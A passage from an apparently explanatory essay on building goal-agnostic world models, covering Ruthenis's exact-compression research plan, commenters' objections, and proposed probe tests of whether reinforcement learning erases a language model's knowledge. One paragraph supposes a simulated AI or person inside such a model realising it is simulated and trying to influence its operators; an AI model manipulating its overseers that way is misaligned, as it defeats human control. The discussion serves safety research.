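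To make the result readable, he would measure its length in a language people understand, such as Python. The compression process could introduce better concepts, but their Python definitions would count toward the length, which would favor short ones. A neural network would be a very long definition because every one of its weights would count. The process that finds the description could still use neural networks, as long as the description itself did not.

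The advantage of this approach over ordinary prediction is that the description has to reproduce the data exactly, so it can't omit the vase just because the vase is small. If some images show the vase broken, the description has to record which ones. But damage that left no trace in the data would still be missing.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first, and best understood, is to find a high-level concept given many examples of the low-level parts that make it up, such as a cell given its molecules. The second is to recognise the same concept in different parts of the data, such as an object that has moved within an image. These two problems depend on each other, because the process learns a concept from examples and uses the concept to recognise them. The third is to divide raw data into suitable examples automatically, for which he says he has only preliminary ideas.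 He hopes the whole programme will take three to five years.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a good world model requires an agent. He thinks only an agent that wants something can decide which facts are worth pursuing, because there is no end to the facts one could work out. For example, somebody who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could discover far more about them than anyone has ever known, including whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases.

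Ruthenis replied that people could decide which subject the model covers by choosing its dataset. He also pointed out that a model need not store every idea in advance. People can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the concept, by combining "triangular" and "light bulb" when they need to. If finding the right combinations requires an agent, a human operator could be that agent.

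This answer addresses part of the objection. It removes the AI's goals from the model but replaces them with the goals of whoever selects the data and asks the questions. The resulting model would be goal-agnostic only within the subject those people chose. The answer also leaves open whether a human operator could search quickly enough to produce the inventions the plan needs.

Other commenters questioned whether the method could work. One said it would take a revolution in program induction, the search for programs that explain data. Researchers in that field have proposed hierarchical concepts for decades and have combined them with neural networks. Ruthenis answered that he was using different theory, and offered to explain his reasons privately. Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that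 something complex, like Wikipedia, can still be easy to navigate.

Other objections concerned safety. A better way to build world models could make agents more dangerous if somebody connected the models to them, and one commenter noted that developers had quickly turned language models into agents. Ruthenis would share the risky parts only with trusted people, but the commenter doubted that this restriction would hold, given how AI companies had behaved.

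A deeper worry is that a model of the world has to include the agents in it. An accurate model might contain a simulated person or AI that works out it is in a simulation and tries to influence the operators. Ruthenis considers this one of the main dangers. He suggests using data about physics or biology, which need not include agents, and predicting agents through general concepts instead of simulating them in detail. The commenter replies that agents have influenced almost all the data we have, so removing them could make the model unreliable.

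The proposal is still a research plan, and Ruthenis expects parts of it to turn out wrong. Other designs may benefit most from its requirement that the description be exact, since most of the omissions discussed so far happen because training lets a model ignore small errors.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

Developers of current language-model agents first train a network to predict text, most of which people wrote for purposes unrelated to the agent's later tasks. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the network for results, such as code that passes its tests. The first stage is a broad form of self-supervised learning and should produce a largely goal-agnostic world model, though not always a coherent one, as the failed map of Manhattan showed. The important question for alignment is how much of that world model remains after the second stage.

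The theory of value equivalence allows the network to either keep or lose its knowledge of vases. If no rewarded task involves vases, reinforcement learning favors neither keeping that knowledge nor erasing it. Training could still erase it by accident if the weights that store it also affect performance on the rewarded tasks.

Reinforcement learning could also add to the world model, because an agent that runs thousands of commands gets direct evidence of what its own actions cause, whereas text describes what other people's actions caused. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that training on long and varied tasks would require a much more accurate world model than training on a few short ones.

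Evidence from other systems is mixed. In the robots that learned from demonstrations, reward and value errors usually made the latent state collapse. But the Craftax transplants suggest that an agent can take on a new goal without changes throughout its network, although the researchers did not test what else the agent still represented.

These results do not show how much reinforcement learning changes what a pretrained language model represents, because the robots' encoders had no comparable pretraining and the Craftax agent learned from rewards from the start. Good performance after the second stage would not show this either, because developers usually measure performance on tasks similar to the ones they reward.

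A direct test would compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers would first train probes on the original model for some variables that the rewarded tasks depend on and some that are irrelevant to those tasks. After reinforcement learning, they would apply the old probes and train new ones, with the usual controls.

| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
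| Works | Works | The representation has hardly changed |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | The information is missing, or no tested probe can read it |

If only the old probe fails, engineers can train a new one. If both fail, retargeting and oversight may lack the information they need. Researchers would also need to test whether the model predicts the effects of actions as well as before, since a variable can stay readable while predictions about it get worse. They could train a second copy of the model on more text for equally long to measure how much change comes from further training of any kind.

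Until such tests give a clear answer, developers can, as a precaution, keep training the network to predict text or observations during reinforcement learning, as Dreamer does with images. They can also save a copy of the network before reinforcement learning starts, which overseers could consult as a separate world model. The later rewards would not have shaped this copy, but it would lack whatever the agent had learned since.
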